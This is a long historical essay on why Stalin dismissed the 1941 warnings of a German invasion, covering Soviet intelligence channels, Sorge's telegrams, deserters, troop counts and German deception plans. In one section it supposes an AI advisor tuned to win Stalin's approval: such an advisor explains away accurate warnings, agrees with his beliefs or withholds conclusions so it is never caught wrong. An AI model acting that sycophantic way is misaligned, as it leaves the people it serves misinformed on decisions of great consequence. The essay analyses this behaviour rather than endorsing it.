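# Stalin's dismissal of the 1941 invasion warnings, and whether an AI advisor tuned to please him would have helped

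## What happened on 22 June 1941, and what is an advisor tuned to please?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union at about four in the morning on 22 June 1941, in an operation code-named Barbarossa. For months, Soviet spies, diplomats and border guards, and several foreign governments, had warned the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, that an attack was coming. He dismissed most of these warnings as disinformation or British attempts to draw him into the war. Historians still disagree about why he did so and how foolish it was. The case also raises the newer question of whether an AI advisor that had learned to win such a leader's approval would have left him better or worse informed than his officials did.

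### The pact and the invasion

Germany and the Soviet Union had a non-aggression treaty when Germany attacked. The German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, and his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, signed it in Moscow on 23 August 1939, and it is known as the Molotov-Ribbentrop Pact. Its two main promises, which open Fordham University's *Text of the Nazi-Soviet Non-Aggression Pact*, were that neither state would attack the other, alone or with other powers, and that neither would support a third power that went to war with the other. The ministers also signed a secret protocol on territory in eastern Europe, available in translation from German History in Documents and Images. In its closing clauses, Germany disclaimed any political interest in Bessarabia, then part of Romania, and both sides promised to keep the protocol secret.

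The arrangement was useful to both sides. *When Stalin Was Caught Napping* (Greenspan, 2016) describes how it freed Hitler to invade Poland days later, and how Stalin went on to occupy Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and large parts of Poland, Romania and Finland. In his 1989 article *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion*, the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky argues that Stalin wanted a buffer zone, and that Moscow expected to improve its military readiness while Germany and Britain fought each other. Germany's early victories came too quickly for that. Poland fell before Britain had mobilised its expeditionary force, and France collapsed in the summer of 1940. Nikita Khrushchev later remembered Stalin cursing at the news that the Germans were in Paris, and saying that Hitler would now surely wring Soviet necks.

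Britain, however, did not make peace, so Germany still had an undefeated enemy in the west. Much of what Stalin believed about 1941 depended on that fact. Hitler meant to attack the Soviet Union anyway, and on 18 December 1940 he signed Directive No. 21, the strategic plan for Barbarossa. The Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov points out in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* ("Stalin's Missed Chance") that Hitler set 15 May 1941 as the approximate date for completing preparations and wanted to defeat the Soviet Union before the war with England ended.

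Germany had 34 divisions in the east on 12 March 1941 and 124 on the day of the attack, according to figures Gorodetsky takes from an earlier military history. The front ran about 2,000 miles, from the Baltic to the Black Sea. Molotov announced the invasion in a radio broadcast, which Fordham University reproduces. He told the country that German troops had attacked without presenting any claims or declaring war, and that their aircraft had bombed Zhitomir, Kiev, Sevastopol and other cities.

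Stalin had posted his forces close to the new border. In his review of David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, the CIA historian Donald Steury (2006) describes how German units broke through and encircled hundreds of thousands of soldiers, while the Luftwaffe smashed the Soviet air force on the ground. Within weeks, by Greenspan's account, the invaders were more than 400 miles inside the country. They stalled outside Moscow that winter, but the Red Army did not get back to the line of June 1941 until 1944.

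### Who reported to Stalin

Stalin had plenty of sources. Steury mentions one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Most of the Soviet reporting came through four channels.

Until February 1941, the NKVD, the interior commissariat, ran state security's spies abroad. The government then created a separate state security commissariat, the NKGB, whose foreign branch had agents in Berlin and London. Pavel Fitin, the head of that branch, could see Stalin in person. In his memoirs, *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Fitin, 2015), written in 1970, he recalls a conversation with Stalin on 17 June 1941, five days before the invasion, and says that a sense of alarm never left him afterwards.

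The Red Army had a rival intelligence service with its own networks, the General Staff's Intelligence Directorate, later known as the GRU. General Filipp Golikov ran it in 1941, and its agents included Richard Sorge, who drew on contacts in the German embassy in Tokyo. Soviet diplomats, such as Ivan Maisky, the ambassador in London, reported to Molotov's foreign commissariat. The border troops also did intelligence work, and the Polish historian Piotr Kołakowski describes how the staffs of the Ukrainian, Belorussian and Baltic districts organised it against Germany. He counts 82 Soviet networks active in German-occupied Poland in mid-1940, many of them within 100 kilometres of the frontier. Meltyukhov also lists the navy and the Comintern, the Moscow-led organisation of foreign communist parties, among the Soviet bodies that gathered intelligence.

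No central office compared these services' reports. Czak (2014), in *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, describes military intelligence, the NKVD and the NKGB as independent bodies that each struggled to alert the leadership, and finds that their combined picture stayed muddled until the beginning of June. Golikov's summaries contained conclusions, but he represented only one service, and according to Steury he suppressed or altered reports that did not fit what Stalin already thought.

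Stalin seems to have wanted intelligence without his officers' analysis. Alexander Orlov, a Soviet intelligence officer who broke with Moscow in 1938, calls him "his own intelligence boss" in *The Theory and Practice of Soviet Intelligence*. By Orlov's account, Stalin ordered his officers in 1932 to stop sending him their quarterly surveys of foreign countries, which mixed secret data with their own hypotheses. After that he received the best of the raw material: summaries of stolen documents and reports from exceptionally well-placed informants. "Don't tell me what you think," he would tell his intelligence chiefs, "give me the facts and the source."

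But facts about troop trains have to be interpreted, and a leader who bans his analysts' hypotheses ends up relying on his own. Orlov gives an example from 1936. Stalin asked Artuzov, the deputy chief of military intelligence, which side Poland would take in a war of the Soviet Union, France and England against Germany, Italy and Japan. Artuzov answered that Poland would stand with France and England, and Stalin called him a jackass. Stalin reasoned that if Poland opposed Germany, German mechanised divisions would crush it on their way east, whereas an alliance with Germany offered it a chance to expand. He worked out what a state's interests required and expected the state to act accordingly. According to Orlov, he reasoned about Hitler in the same way in 1941.

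Orlov's testimony needs careful handling. He had left by 1938, so he has no first-hand knowledge of 1941, and according to a critic in Reviews in History, the historian Boris Volodarsky set out to debunk Orlov's account of his own career as self-serving and misleading. But others support the general picture. Meltyukhov, who holds the contested view that Stalin was planning an attack of his own, also thinks the services' analytical staff in Moscow were too weak to filter out German disinformation before it reached the Kremlin. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, finds that Stalin deliberately kept his distance from the services' findings when making up his mind. Stalin later did the same with intelligence on the American atomic bomb, and Holloway thinks his judgement was sound that time. Still, the habit meant that when Stalin was wrong, nobody had the job of offering a different interpretation.

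### Three beliefs

It helps to take Stalin's conviction apart, because the evidence for its parts is of very uneven quality.

Stalin believed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts. According to Gorodetsky, he told his entourage in the spring of 1941, as news of the German build-up came in, that Germany would keep exactly to its obligations under the pact and would not open a second front until it had settled its account with England. He did not expect that before the middle or end of 1942. If Hitler did mean to start earlier, Stalin said, he would first have to put out peace feelers to England. Gorodetsky takes this from an article that G. Kumanev published in Pravda on 22 June 1989, 48 years after the invasion, so the exact wording deserves some caution. The substance is fairly safe, because Steury also describes Stalin as absolutely convinced that Hitler would try nothing before he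 had dealt with Britain. The expectation of peace feelers gave Stalin a sign to watch for in London.

He also believed that demands would come before any attack. On this ultimatum reading, the German troops on the border were there to back up a negotiation, and there would be time to respond once Berlin stated its terms. The evidence for this belief is thinner. Gorodetsky presents it as what historians usually assume about Stalin and gives no statement from Stalin himself. The best contemporary evidence is a communiqué that the Soviet news agency TASS issued on 13 June and Pravda printed the next day. Its first point, as given in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear*, is that Germany had made no demands on the USSR and was proposing no new agreement, so no negotiations could have taken place. A government waiting for demands might well announce that none had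 arrived, but so might one that only wanted to calm Berlin or its own public. Molotov's complaint on the morning of the invasion, that Germany had presented no claims, also fits the ultimatum reading, but any foreign minister would say the same about a surprise attack.

Stalin also believed that warnings of an attack served Britain. In Soviet usage of 1941, a provocation was an act or false report meant to draw the Soviet Union into war with Germany, and the British had an obvious motive for one because their position was getting worse. The same communiqué reflects this belief. *Moscow's Denial*, a newspaper report of 16 June 1941 in the Papers Past archive, gives the version broadcast by Moscow radio. In it, the Soviet government said that rumours of war had spread particularly after Sir Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador to Moscow, arrived in London, and it blamed forces hostile to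 both Russia and Germany that were anxious to spread the war.

The beliefs supported each other. If a rational Hitler could not attack in 1941, a coming ultimatum would explain the divisions on the border. Anyone who insisted that an attack was coming then needed a motive for saying so, and Britain had one. Still, a person could accept one of these beliefs and reject the others. Hitler might have issued an ultimatum in June 1941 and invaded when Stalin refused it, even if that meant fighting on two fronts. And a report from a Soviet spy in Berlin had no visible connection with Britain, so Stalin could dismiss it only by supposing that somebody had deceived or turned the spy.

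### Approval, beliefs and interests

A principal is the person whose wishes or interests an advisor serves. Stalin was Fitin and Golikov's principal, and he would have been the principal of any AI advisor in the Kremlin. Today's AI advisors are built on language models, systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. One known fault of these models is sycophancy, the tendency to favour what the user believes or wants to hear over what the evidence supports.

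Answering the question about Stalin requires imagining two AI systems. Developers train a leader-pleasing advisor on a single leader's approval of its answers, and an accuracy-trained advisor on whether its judgements prove correct. These descriptions don't settle how either system would have behaved in June 1941, partly because "pleasing Stalin" could mean winning his approval, agreeing with his stated beliefs or serving his interests.

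Suppose an agent in Berlin reports in mid-June that Germany has finished its preparations and may strike at any moment. An advisor tuned to support Stalin's stated beliefs would explain the report away by pointing out that Germany was still at war with Britain, that it had made no demands, and that Britain would benefit if Moscow panicked.

An advisor that served Stalin's interests would have had a reason to tell him what he did not want to hear, because he stood to lose most of his frontier armies and possibly his regime. It would not necessarily have called for full mobilisation, since Stalin also had a real interest in not triggering an avoidable war while his army was unready. The right advice depended on how probable the attack was and on what the army could do without alarming the Germans.

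An advisor tuned to win Stalin's approval is the hardest of these to predict. It would produce whatever he rewarded when he read it, which would often, but not necessarily, be agreement. If Orlov is right about Stalin's contempt for opinions, such an advisor might have learned to hand over documents without conclusions, so that it could never be caught in an error. It might also have learned to outdo him in suspicion by finding a British intrigue he had not thought of. Stalin could have sincerely said that he wanted only the truth and still have rewarded something else. He also gave or withheld his approval on the day a report reached his desk, before the invasion on 22 June put the reports to the decisive test.

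An advisor trained for accuracy does not necessarily serve the leader's interests either. It could give the right probability of an attack in a form that Stalin would ignore and still score well for accuracy.

### What can count as evidence

No such system existed in 1941, so any claim about one is counterfactual, and the available evidence bears on it only indirectly.

The documentary record shows what an advisor would have read and how Stalin treated the people who brought him information, but it is distorted. In 1989 Gorodetsky could still write that there was no testimony at all about Stalin's intentions on the eve of the war. Russian archives have since released a good deal, including three document collections that Murphy used, but Steury calls these collections selective. Meltyukhov complains that editors have tended to publish the reports that later events confirmed and leave out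 the less reliable ones, so the warnings look clearer in print than they did on arrival. Anyone who judges an imaginary advisor by the published warnings alone therefore underestimates how hard its task would have been. Steury doubts that historians will ever settle what Stalin believed, since his actions and words are only a guide to it.

Experiments with current language models show how systems behave when people's approval shapes their training. However, those people are mostly ordinary users or paid raters, and none of them had Stalin's power over everyone else who might have contradicted the machine. Researchers also cannot ask a current model to play the advisor of June 1941 and trust its answer, because the model has learned from many texts that mention the invasion.

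Economists and other theorists have also studied when an informed advisor will pass on what he knows to a decision-maker whose aims or opinions differ from his own. Their results follow from stated assumptions, so applying them here requires checking whether those assumptions hold for Stalin and the officials who reported to him.

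## What did Soviet spies, attachés and German deserters report, and how accurate were they?

By the end of 1940 Soviet sources were correctly reporting that Germany was preparing to attack. They were much less reliable about when it would attack and what would have to happen first, and many of their errors fitted what Stalin already believed. Many sources were repeating what others had told them, so it helps to ask what each one could have seen or heard in person.

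### Berlin, Bucharest and Prague

The first serious warning reached Moscow eleven days after Hitler signed the Barbarossa directive. On 29 December 1940 General Vasily Tupikov, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin, reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March 1941. Rudolf von Scheliha, a diplomat in the German Foreign Ministry, had passed on the information through the journalist Ilse Stöbe. Moscow asked for clarification and was told on 4 January that the report was based on a highly secret order from Hitler, known to very few people, and not on rumour.

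But the source had not seen the order, as Meltyukhov points out, and the second message contained a serious mistake. It said the Germans expected to bring Britain to its knees in the spring, which would free their hands in the east. Anyone in Moscow who believed this would have concluded that Britain had to fall first, whereas the directive called for defeating the Soviet Union first. Meltyukhov still counts the report as a major success for Soviet intelligence, but he rejects the popular claim that Moscow had the main points of Barbarossa within a week. The agents had learned that Hitler had taken some decision about the Soviet Union, but not its terms or its code name.

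The NKGB's best sources in Berlin were two committed opponents of Hitler. Arvid Harnack, code-named Corsican, was an official in the Economics Ministry, and Harro Schulze-Boysen, code-named Starshina (Russian for sergeant-major), was an officer in the Air Ministry. Harnack could learn at first hand about trade and economic planning for conquered territory, and Schulze-Boysen about reconnaissance flights and bombing targets. Neither man attended Hitler's conferences, so on dates and intentions they could only repeat what colleagues told them. In April Schulze-Boysen reported that an ultimatum would come before any attack, demanding that the Soviet Union join Germany's alliance with Italy and Japan, but none came. On 17 June the NKGB sent Stalin the network's report that Germany had finished its preparations. That report was right, but the same network had also told him to expect demands.

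German deception produced reams of Soviet reports that predicted both war and blackmail, according to a narrative of the last day of peace on the military history website Weapons and Warfare. If the blackmail was real, war might still be avoidable.

Even an accurate report from the Balkans did not necessarily suggest an attack on the Soviet Union. On 12 March the Soviet envoy in Bucharest, A. I. Lavrentyev, and his Yugoslav colleague discussed the German troops moving into Romania and Bulgaria and a possible attack on Greece, according to a record in the Presidential Library's archive catalogue *March*. They were right about both, and Germany invaded Greece on 6 April. Until then, Gorodetsky notes, the Balkan campaign partly explained the German concentrations, so a careful reader in Moscow could accept every fact from Bucharest and still see no threat to the Soviet Union.

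The best-known report from Prague is harder to trust because it rests largely on the memory of Ismail Akhmedov, a military intelligence officer who later defected. He recalled that a Czech informant had reported in April that the Škoda arms works had orders to stop filling Soviet contracts. A factory insider could well have known this first-hand.

### Sorge in Tokyo

Richard Sorge is the most famous of these spies, and popular accounts tend to overstate his accuracy. *A Fresh Look at a Legendary Spy* (Saitō, 2023) credits him with accurate reports that warned of the attack, but his telegrams varied in accuracy.

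Sorge was born in Baku in 1895 to a German father and a Russian mother. He arrived in Japan in September 1933 as a correspondent for German newspapers, having joined the Nazi Party as cover. According to Shimizu's *Undecided Decision*, his most important source was Eugen Ott, the German military attaché and, from 1938, the ambassador. According to Oleson's *Richard Sorge* (2024), Sorge often worked out of the embassy. He helped with its intelligence work while drawing information from it.

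That gave him superb access to the embassy, but the embassy was far from Hitler's headquarters. Moscow had sent Sorge to find out whether Japan would attack the Soviet Union. His information about German plans had either reached Ott from Berlin or come from officers passing through Tokyo. If Berlin misled its own diplomats, Sorge would repeat the error. Meltyukhov thinks Sorge unwittingly passed on German disinformation in this way.

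Sorge warned in 1940 that Germany might soon attack. Oleson says officials at military intelligence wrote "doubtful material" on the report. In April 1941 Sorge learned from the senior German military attaché that the invasion plans were complete. On 2 May, in a telegram since published, he reported that Hitler was determined to crush the Soviet Union and would decide alone whether to begin that month or after the war with England.

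On 12 May, in Oleson's account, two military envoys from Berlin briefed Ott and Sorge on the attack. A week later Sorge telegraphed that war might begin at the end of the month, though the danger might also pass for that year. He put the German force at nine army corps made up of 150 divisions. Nine corps could not contain that many, since a corps has only a few divisions, so he presumably meant nine armies. He also passed on Berlin's estimate that Leningrad would fall within two months, but the Germans never took the city.

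Sorge's figure of 150 divisions was close to the size of the eventual invasion force. Germany attacked with 154 by one count, so the envoys seem to have known roughly what the plan was. But the figure was far too high for the border in mid-May, when most of those divisions were not yet in place.

In his best message, on 30 May, Sorge reported that Berlin had told Ott to expect the invasion in the latter half of June and that Ott was 95 per cent certain of war. Two days later Sorge moved the date to about 15 June, relying on an officer who had left Berlin in early May. On 15 June he passed on a German courier's belief that the war would not start until the end of the month, and added that the military attaché did not know whether there would be a war. On 20 June he wrote that Ott considered war inevitable, but he gave no date. His radio operator, Max Clausen, sent that message the next day.

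Shimizu nevertheless writes that Sorge reported the starting date correctly, and many popular accounts quote a mid-June telegram in which he names 22 June. Historians dispute whether that telegram is genuine. His message of 20 June counts against it, because it doesn't give the date, and Sorge would probably have included it if he had known it. It seems fairer to say that Sorge predicted the right fortnight at the end of May and then wavered.

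Moscow doubted Sorge for several reasons. He was a German who belonged to the Nazi Party and helped the German embassy with its intelligence work, so he was easy to suspect of serving both sides. The officers who had known him longest were mostly gone. Kołakowski (2001), in *Rozpoznanie przez sowiecki wywiad niemieckich przygotowań na ziemiach polskich*, records that the NKVD shot more than half the staff of military intelligence's central office during the purges and replaced its leadership down to the heads of department. Clausen, who transmitted Sorge's reports, had also lost his enthusiasm for the work and began cutting them before sending, so Moscow received inaccurate versions. Oleson thinks this may explain part of the scepticism.

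Sorge also tended to report his sources' opinions without choosing between them. In a telegram of 3 July, which Shimizu reproduces, he reported that the Japanese government had decided to keep to its neutrality pact with Moscow. He had learned this through Hotsumi Ozaki, an adviser to the prime minister. But he also included the German attaché's belief that Japan would attack within five weeks, and Ozaki's own guess of six. Shimizu finds that the right answer was obscured by the other opinions. Stalin had asked for this kind of reporting, with facts and sources but not his officers' conclusions, but somebody in Moscow still had to work out which source to believe.

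### The German ambassador's hint

In early May, while Sorge was in Tokyo hearing about the planned attack, the German ambassador in Moscow, Count Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, tried to prevent it. He had seen Hitler in Berlin on 28 April and came back fearing war, although nobody had told him the plan or the date. He then held several private conversations with Vladimir Dekanozov, the Soviet ambassador to Berlin, who was in Moscow at the time.

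Accounts of what Schulenburg told Dekanozov differ. In some memoirs he plainly warns that Hitler will attack. In the Soviet records of their conversations, he says that rumours of war are damaging relations and suggests that Stalin write to Hitler to ease tensions. The records deserve more weight because Dekanozov made them at the time, though he had good reason to leave out anything that would anger Stalin.

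Steury calls Schulenburg's warning "nothing short of bizarre", and Moscow understandably found it hard to use. An ambassador was going behind his own government's back to help the country it meant to invade. If he was sincere, he was risking his life. If he was acting on orders, Berlin wanted Stalin to open negotiations, which would have fitted the ultimatum reading very well. His hint that Stalin should write to Hitler was compatible with both explanations.

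Schulenburg's embassy was poorly informed. ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, a guide to captured German diplomatic papers, includes a message of 15 April in which his deputy warned Berlin that delay in marking out the common border would arouse Soviet mistrust. The deputy would not have worried much about this if he had known the date of an invasion. When Molotov asked Schulenburg on the evening of 21 June why Germany was dissatisfied, the ambassador replied that he lacked the information to answer.

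### Deserters and the last evening

The evidence improved sharply in the last two days before the invasion, because by then people were acting on the German plans. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing their loading or unloading. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* lists a 21 June telegram in which the security chief in Leningrad reported that a German firm was recalling its specialists by the 22nd and that hostilities would begin within days.

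At about seven that evening Gerhard Kegel, a Soviet spy on the staff of the German embassy in Moscow, met his handler for the second time that day. He said that embassy staff who lived elsewhere had orders to move into the building at once, and that everyone expected war that night. Within an hour, according to Weapons and Warfare, Golikov had sent this by courier to Stalin, Molotov and Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar. Even Dekanozov, who knew how the Kremlin treated people who contradicted it, was now reporting from Berlin that an invasion was imminent, but Stalin remarked that he was "not such a smart fellow".

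German deserters had also begun to cross the frontier. The most famous is Alfred Liskow, a furniture maker from Kolberg, born in 1910, who had been a communist before he joined the army. His unit, the 222nd Infantry Regiment, was stationed near Sokal, north of Lwów. At about nine in the evening on 21 June, he swam across the river Bug, surrendered to Soviet border guards and told them that the German army would attack at dawn.

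Liskow was right, and his source was about as direct as an ordinary soldier could have, since his commanders had to tell their men about the attack. But they did so very late. His news reached Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, through the commander of the Kiev military district at around midnight, about four hours before the attack.

The German deserter whom Stalin and his generals discussed in the Kremlin crossed over before Liskow, though many accounts say he was Liskow. Zhukov had telephoned Stalin about the man earlier in the evening, and he and Timoshenko entered Stalin's office to discuss him at 8.50, shortly before Liskow got into the water. Zhukov's memoirs also distinguish two deserters. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the earlier one over to provoke a conflict, and Timoshenko answered that he and Zhukov believed the man was telling the truth.

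After the invasion, Soviet propagandists made Liskow a hero, and a children's newspaper printed his story on 28 June. The authorities arrested him in January 1942, cleared him that July and sent him to Siberia, where he disappeared. One story says that Stalin had a German deserter shot on the night of the invasion for spreading false information. The deserter may have been Liskow or somebody else. If it was Liskow, the date is wrong, because he was still alive in 1942.

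### Eighty-seven warnings and forty-seven dates

Writers usually show how much Stalin ignored by counting the warnings. Steury's review of Murphy gives a count of 87 but does not say who made it. Shimizu, drawing on the archive that Vasili Mitrokhin brought out of the KGB, gives more than a hundred reports from state security in 1941 alone. The figure of 47 correct dates comes from a June 2011 interview in Komsomolskaya Pravda with the Russian military historian Arsen Martirosyan. He said Soviet intelligence had named the exact or almost exact date 47 times in the last ten days before the invasion, according to a BBC story excerpted in History News Network's *Nazi invasion of USSR*.

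These numbers mean little without a definition of a warning. Steury thinks Murphy was too generous. Some German troop movements of July 1940 may have had nothing to do with an attack, and Hitler went to Gotenhafen in May 1941 to visit the battleships Bismarck and Tirpitz. "Almost exact" could also mean within a day or within a week. The reports were not independent of one another either. If five agents heard the same rumour from the Berlin ministries, Moscow would receive five reports but learn no more than it would from one. Some of the file also came from other people's intelligence. The Presidential Library lists a note of 19 May in which the NKGB passed on an excerpt from a British review of German preparations.

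Stalin's file also contained many invasion dates that had turned out wrong. Weapons and Warfare counts at least fourteen predictions that had expired by 21 June. The first, in a report from Berlin of 29 December, was March 1941. Later ones included 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 20 May, 25 May, the beginning of June and several versions of 15 June. Some were so broad that they hardly predicted anything, such as "summer 1941 before the harvest gathering". The only two forecasts still open were one of 22–25 June, received on 16 June, and one of 21 or 22 June.

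Some of the wrong dates may have come from good information. The 15 May date in Hitler's directive was only approximate, and he did not settle on 22 June until 30 April, so nobody could have reported the right day before then. An agent who named the middle of May early in the spring may have been right about the plan at the time. The report that gave 6 April may have attached a real date to the wrong country, since Germany attacked Yugoslavia and Greece that day.

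The historian Kirill Anderson, interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, says that the warnings all gave different days and that the agencies contradicted each other, with military intelligence marking some warnings as British provocations. He says Stalin preferred the reports that put the war later. Meltyukhov concludes that Soviet intelligence never gave the leadership an unambiguous answer about Germany's intentions for that summer. Steury argues that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that he alone was to blame. These two views conflict less than they seem to. By June the sources agreed that a huge German force was assembling, and most of them expected war, but they disagreed about when it would start and whether Germany would make demands first.

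### How many divisions?

The troops themselves were harder to hide than the date, and counting them should have been the surest check on everything else. Gorodetsky reproduces these figures for the actual German build-up:

| Date in 1941 | German divisions in the east | German divisions in the Balkans |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 34 | 15 |
| 23 April | 59 | 17 |
| 5 June | 100 | 13 |
| 22 June | 124 | 7 |

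The German force in the east more than tripled in fifteen weeks, and 65 of its 124 divisions arrived in the last two months. Weapons and Warfare gives a higher total of 154 German divisions on the day of the attack, probably because it includes reserves and troops on other sectors.

Soviet military intelligence did not see an increase of that size, because its early estimates were too high. Golikov's summary of 5 May put 103 to 107 German divisions opposite the Soviet Union. If the build-up ran evenly between the dates in the table, the true figure was about 70. At the end of May he raised his estimate to between 120 and 122. His estimates therefore showed the German force growing by about 15 per cent during May, while the actual force grew by more than three-quarters between early May and the invasion.

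An analyst detects a surge by comparing this month's count with last month's. If last month's count already includes thirty-odd divisions that do not exist, thirty real ones can arrive and the total will hardly change. By 22 June Golikov's number was close to Gorodetsky's figure and well below the 154. But his counts had barely changed over time, and a steady count suggests an army sitting on the border to make an impression.

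Golikov also overestimated the size of the whole German army, putting it at about 285 divisions when it had a little over 200. He placed about two-fifths of his total in the east, slightly more (122 to 126 divisions) against Britain, and the rest in reserve. Stalin would have expected roughly this split while Hitler was still at war in the west. In reality, well over half the army was facing the Soviet Union.

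Soviet military intelligence had been making overestimates like these for years. At the end of 1938, Meltyukhov writes, it believed that Germany had 7,300 tanks, when eight months later Germany had 3,474. It based its next estimates on the inflated figures, and the numbers kept growing. The overestimates may also have misled the General Staff. If Military Review's *Intelligence service. The first three months of 1941* is right, General Staff planners concluded from the overcounts of late 1940 that Germany would commit 173 divisions to an attack. The 120 or so divisions that Golikov reported at the end of May would then have seemed about 50 too few.

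At eight in the evening on 22 June, Soviet military intelligence issued its first report of the war, translated as *Intelligence report No. 1 of the Intelligence Directorate of the General Staff*. Its officers wrote that the day's fighting had confirmed their 20 June data on the German forces at the border. They may well have been right about which divisions were there, but they had been wrong about what share of the German army those divisions made up and how recently many of them had arrived.

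## How did Germany explain the troops on the Soviet border?

German planners expected the Soviet Union to notice the troops. On 5 December 1940 General Franz Halder, the chief of the army's General Staff, presented his plan for the campaign to Hitler. He said that assembling the forces would take eight weeks, and that the Soviet Union could no longer miss the preparations from early April, or mid-April at the latest. The Russian historian Vyacheslav Dashichev describes the meeting in *Крах плана «Барбаросса»* ("The Collapse of Plan Barbarossa"). Yet in the directive he signed thirteen days later, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Directive No. 21* (1940), Hitler treated it as decisive that nobody detect the intention to attack. If Moscow was going to see the divisions, that intention could stay secret only if Moscow misread their purpose. So German officials gave other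 reasons for the divisions, and changed them as the build-up grew.

### Rest, the Balkans and defence

Germany's first explanation was that the troops needed somewhere to rest and train. After France fell in the summer of 1940, Germany began moving divisions into occupied Poland. That August the high command ordered a building programme, called Aufbau Ost ("Construction East"), there and in eastern Germany. By Dashichev's account it covered communications, airfields, depots and barracks. British bombers were attacking western Germany, so it was plausible that an army with no immediate campaign would train further east.

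On 6 September 1940, nine months before the invasion, General Alfred Jodl told German military intelligence (the Abwehr) what to make the Russians believe. Jodl was the high command's chief of operations. He wanted the Russians to think that Germany was not preparing an offensive, but also to understand that strong German forces in Poland could protect German interests, especially in the Balkans. The Abwehr was to obscure the total number of troops by explaining their movements as training and regrouping.

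In early 1941 the Balkan campaign gave Germany a better explanation for the troops, because it was largely true and Soviet diplomats in the region could confirm it. But mainland Greece fell at the end of April, and trains kept carrying troops east after that.

German officials also said that the troops were there for defence. Hitler's directive told commanders to word their orders as precautions in case Russia changed its attitude towards Germany. This story also helped keep the plan secret inside the German army, where thousands of officers had to prepare for a campaign that few of them could know about. Hitler told a version of it to allies too. In March 1941 he was trying to persuade the Japanese foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, to attack British possessions in Asia. He said that Russia could not interfere because 150 German divisions stood on its western border. Dashichev quotes the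 figure without comment, but it was several times too high. Matsuoka travelled home through Moscow, and if he repeated the number there, it would have supported Golikov's overcounts.

### The orders of February and May

Germany's boldest explanation was that the build-up was a feint to distract from attacks elsewhere. Hitler approved this deception at a conference on 3 February 1941. According to the conference report, the concentration of troops for Barbarossa was to be carried out "as a feint for Sea Lion", the plan to invade Britain, and for Marita, the attack on Greece. Hitler also accepted that Germany could not conclude agreements with the neighbouring states that were to join the invasion, except Romania, until secrecy no longer mattered. Prosecutors at Nuremberg read the report into the record on 10 December 1945, and the history website PHDN reproduces the transcript.

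Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command, turned this into detailed guidelines on 15 February, which divided the deception into two periods. Until about the middle of April, German staffs were to maintain the uncertainty about what Hitler would do next. After that, when they could no longer hide the preparations, the staffs were to present Barbarossa as the greatest deception in the history of war, meant to distract from the final preparations against England. Halder had given Hitler the same dividing line in December. The guidelines also suggested measures such as attaching English interpreters to units and issuing maps of England.

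The second order, dated 12 May, set the second phase to begin on 22 May, when the railways would switch to their densest timetable for troop trains. From then on, staffs were to work harder at presenting the eastern concentration as a manoeuvre to mislead the enemy in the west, and to keep up the preparations against England with particular energy. Some formations in the east were to receive preliminary orders for a move west. The order allowed cruder deception as the attack approached, presumably because Moscow would have less time to check it. It also warned that the whole effort would be wasted if German soldiers learned of the attack and talked about it.

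Because of these instructions, an officer who had seen an order to move west could repeat it to a Soviet agent without lying, and deserters such as Liskow had nothing to tell until the final hours.

The feint story could also explain away evidence against it. A feint has to be large and visible to work, so every additional division could count as proof that Germany was bluffing. The story explained the details of the deployment less well, because a bluff aimed at London needed troops that London could detect but did not obviously need full ammunition dumps a few miles from the Soviet frontier. Someone who asked what the troops were doing, as well as how many there were, had a better chance of recognizing the deception.

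### Shark, Harpoon and Crete

To pass off the eastern build-up as a feint, Germany needed something in the west that looked like the real operation, so it mounted two deceptions, Haifisch ("Shark") and Harpune ("Harpoon"). In *Stalin Deceived*, the military historian Earl Ziemke describes them as simulated preparations for invading Britain from France and Norway, which the high command began in February to hide the deployment in the east.

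Under Haifisch, the navy was supposed to carry German forces from ports between Rotterdam and Cherbourg to four landing places on England's south coast, between Folkestone and Worthing. The northern part of Harpune simulated an attack on the east coast from Norway and Denmark. One surviving file, which the German Federal Archives catalogue as *Vortäuschung der Planung eines Angriffs gegen die englische Ostküste* ("Simulated planning of an attack on the English east coast"), includes an August 1940 army leaflet on coastal fighting. Germany was still seriously preparing to invade at that time, so the staffs in Norway could reuse genuine material, and many of the soldiers who took part probably could not tell the exercise from a real plan.

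The fake date for the landing was 1 August 1941. Anyone who believed it had reason to think the troops in the east would stay put through June and July.

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, also faked a leak about an invasion of Britain. German airborne troops had just captured Crete from British and Commonwealth forces, and on 13 June the *Völkischer Beobachter*, the Nazi Party's newspaper, carried his article "Crete as an Example", which hinted that Britain might be next. The authorities confiscated the edition, but only after copies had reached foreign correspondents in Berlin, who were meant to think that Goebbels had revealed a secret and was in disgrace. His diary shows that he had planned both the article and the confiscation, with Hitler's approval, and was delighted with himself.

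It is much harder to show that the article influenced Stalin. It appeared on the day TASS issued its communiqué denying the rumours of war, so the Soviet government had settled its public position before anyone in Moscow could have considered the article. The communiqué does show that Moscow was willing to offer innocent explanations for the troops. TASS said that German forces released from the Balkans were moving to eastern and north-eastern Germany, presumably for reasons unconnected with Soviet-German relations, but did not say what those reasons were. Stalin may have believed this, or he may have been inviting confirmation from Berlin, which did not reply.

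### The "Lyceum man"

Besides newspapers and sham landings, which reached everybody, the Germans had a private channel to the Kremlin through the NKGB's own station in Berlin. In a study of German intelligence before the invasion, the Russian scholar Andrei Kokoshin (2014) writes that the Abwehr and the foreign minister's intelligence bureau both fed disinformation to the Soviet leadership, especially from the end of 1940. The best-known person the bureau used was the Latvian journalist Orests Berlings.

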